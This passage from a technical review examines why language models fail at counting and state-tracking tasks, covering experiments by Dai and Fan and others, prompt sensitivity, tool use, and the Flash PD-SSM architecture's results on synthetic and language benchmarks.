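|---|---|---|---|
| Give the model the exact method | little improvement | little improvement | large improvement |
| Add irrelevant text but no extra steps | little change | more errors | little change |
| Look for the correct value inside a failing model | missing | present but inexact | possibly never computed |

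Researchers have carried out a version of each experiment. For the Towers of Hanoi, Raju and Netrapalli told the models how to work out every move, and labelled the disks at random so that a memorized solution would not help. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew. Failure to find a plan therefore can't be the main reason for the collapse, although the models may have failed to follow the plan they were given.

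Dai and Fan placed extra text before the symbols in tests of Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. When that text was a reading question or a grid whose answer was printed in the prompt, counting capacity stayed between 90% and 103% of its normal value. This is evidence against noise that depends simply on the total amount of text. It doesn't rule out noise from similar tokens, which Raju and Netrapalli consider the main problem. A better test would add symbols that closely resemble the ones being counted but should be left out of the count.

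Evidence from inside the models is mixed on whether they run out of states. In Gemma 3 27B, a simple readout of the count stopped working at about the point where the answers failed, which is consistent with running out of states. In the later study of six models, the readout from early layers kept rising with the true count beyond that point, though more slowly and no longer exactly. The readout from the last layer fell as the true count rose. This resembles Karim and colleagues' finding that the information was still present but did not reach the answer. Dai and Fan call it a collapse in the later layers and no longer describe it as running out of states.

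If counting used up a limited resource, other demanding work should reduce the capacity to count. The first version reported such interference in GPT-5.4 mini. In the revised version, each model's capacity clearly fell with only one kind of extra task. Claude Sonnet 5 fell to 67% of its normal capacity while following a chain of references, and Gemini 3.7 Flash fell to 81% while applying a rule to a grid. Gemini's drop was not clearly larger than the drop from an easy grid of the same length.

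Counting accuracy also falls more abruptly than the noise formula would suggest. In the formula with *q* = 2, the length has to grow 2.7-fold for accuracy to fall from 80% to 20%. Counting accuracy typically falls that far when the length grows by about a tenth, which would require a *q* of about 150, whereas the fitted values for other tasks range from 0.24 to 13.9. However, the formula averages over many random inputs of the same length, while a counting test has only one string per length. With no mix of easy and hard strings to average over, a sharp drop is less surprising. Measuring one model on many random inputs at each length, for both kinds of task, would make the comparison fair.

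Each explanation could also hold for a different task. A flip-flop model has only two values to store, so it can hardly run out of states, but noise from competing writes could still affect it. Counting requires another distinct value for every extra item, so a model could run out of states.

### Whether tools and written reasoning make these errors irrelevant

A short program can count letters or multiply two numbers perfectly, so nobody needs a language model for either task. Raju and Netrapalli accept that models can easily write such programs. Sato replies that a model still has to decide when to use a tool and what to do with the result, and may do a small multiplication itself in the middle of a longer argument. Models can also make mistakes when passing data to a tool. When Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a sequence into a tool call, the copies were exact only up to a few hundred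 items.

Written reasoning helps with some of these tasks but not others. In 77 models that can run with or without reasoning, turning it on did not change the median counting capacity and used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan think this is because the items are identical, so a note such as "40 so far" can't be matched to a place in the sequence. On tasks where the running value had a name, such as following references or updating variables, three models handled loads up to several times their counting capacity.

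Writing down the stored bit would solve the flip-flop task, but Liu and colleagues argue that it would not solve a flip-flop inside a step too small to write out. Karim and colleagues' task comes closest to testing that claim, because the model has to retrieve a value in one step, but it provides little evidence about models much larger than 3 billion weights. The errors of large reasoning models on long tasks show that written steps don't guarantee success, but not that a glitch inside a step caused those errors.

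### Errors caused by the prompt

A flip-flop network learns its task from millions of reads, whereas a language model has to infer it from a few sentences, so some of its errors reflect misunderstanding or formatting. In the first counting study, about 5% of replies contained no valid single number, and Dai and Fan counted replies without a readable number as failures. Some symbols are also harder to count than others. In the revised study, one leading model counted to 89 when commas separated the letters but only to 19 when section signs did.

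Testers can measure this effect by varying the prompt. Dai and Fan tested 16 models with 11 combinations of symbols and separators. Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variance in the logarithm of capacity, and the choice of symbols for 6%. The rest came from random variation and interactions between the two factors. The ranking of the models is therefore fairly reliable, but the exact capacity of any one model is not. Among six open models with similar capacities, the choice of symbols mattered almost as much as the choice of model.

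Asking for the answer in words instead of digits made little difference on average. In seven configurations, the capacity with words was between 80% and 128% of the capacity with digits, with a median of 100%. Gemini 3.7 Flash still gave many answers that were exactly 100 too low, so its errors did not come from writing the final number in digits.

These checks reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Liu and colleagues suggested training or fine-tuning language models on flip-flop text, which would remove the misunderstanding. But fine-tuning also changes the model, so its error rate may be different afterwards.

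### From synthetic tasks to ordinary language

Architecture designers need to know whether better results on synthetic tasks carry over to language, and *Flash PD-SSM* (May 2026) tests this directly. Its state space model learns a set of transition tables and uses the current token to select one, much as a finite automaton does. One layer can represent any deterministic automaton if its state is large enough.

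The researchers trained it on four synthetic tasks, including parity and arithmetic with remainders, using strings of up to 40 symbols, and tested it on strings of up to 256. It averaged 96.3% over five seeds, compared with 47.7% for a Transformer and 35% for guessing. They then added up to four new layers of various kinds to the existing hybrid language models Granite 4 and Nemotron-H, and trained only those layers. The models then had to track the contents of boxes in English texts with many more changes than in training.

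| New layers | Average on four synthetic tasks | Granite 4, 3B | Granite 4, 7B | Nemotron-H, 9B | Nemotron-H, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 58.9% | 85.3% | 87.7% | 79.9% | 89.1% |
| DeltaNet | 62.5% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 82.0% | 90.5% |
| Mamba-3 | 73.0% | 85.3% | 77.1% | training unstable | 82.3% |
| Flash PD-SSM | 96.3% | 90.7% | 89.8% | 89.9% | 91.8% |

Flash PD-SSM came first on the synthetic tasks and on five of the seven language models in the study. Its lead was more than 20 percentage points on the synthetic tasks but between 1 and 8 on the language models in the table. Mamba-3, second on the synthetic tasks, came last on the two largest models it could be trained with and first on the two smallest Granite models, which are not in the table. So the synthetic scores were some guide to the best design but did not predict the order of the others. The box test also doesn't measure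 rare errors, because about one answer in ten was still wrong.

Good state tracking alone doesn't make a good language model. A language model with 230 million weights, made only of Flash PD-SSM layers, averaged 41.8% on eight standard tests, below the Transformer's 43.7%. It did especially badly at predicting the last word of a passage, which requires recalling details from the text. A hybrid with attention at every third layer scored 44.0%. In a hybrid with 3 billion weights, replacing eight Gated DeltaNet layers with Flash PD-SSM raised the average from 58.1% to 59.7%. PaTH attention also did better than RoPE on both flip-flops and most language tests, so a design can improve on synthetic tasks without getting worse at language.

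Counting capacity has a looser link to practical work. Dai and Fan compared it with public benchmarks, including the time horizon from the evaluation group METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Models that counted further tended to have longer time horizons, even after allowing for their general ability. For knowledge and coding benchmarks, the link was weak or disappeared after the same adjustment. A correlation across models doesn't show that lapses in counting cause agents to fail, and Dai and Fan leave that as a hypothesis. Testing it would require checking records of failed agent runs to see whether the agent had lost track of something it needed to remember.
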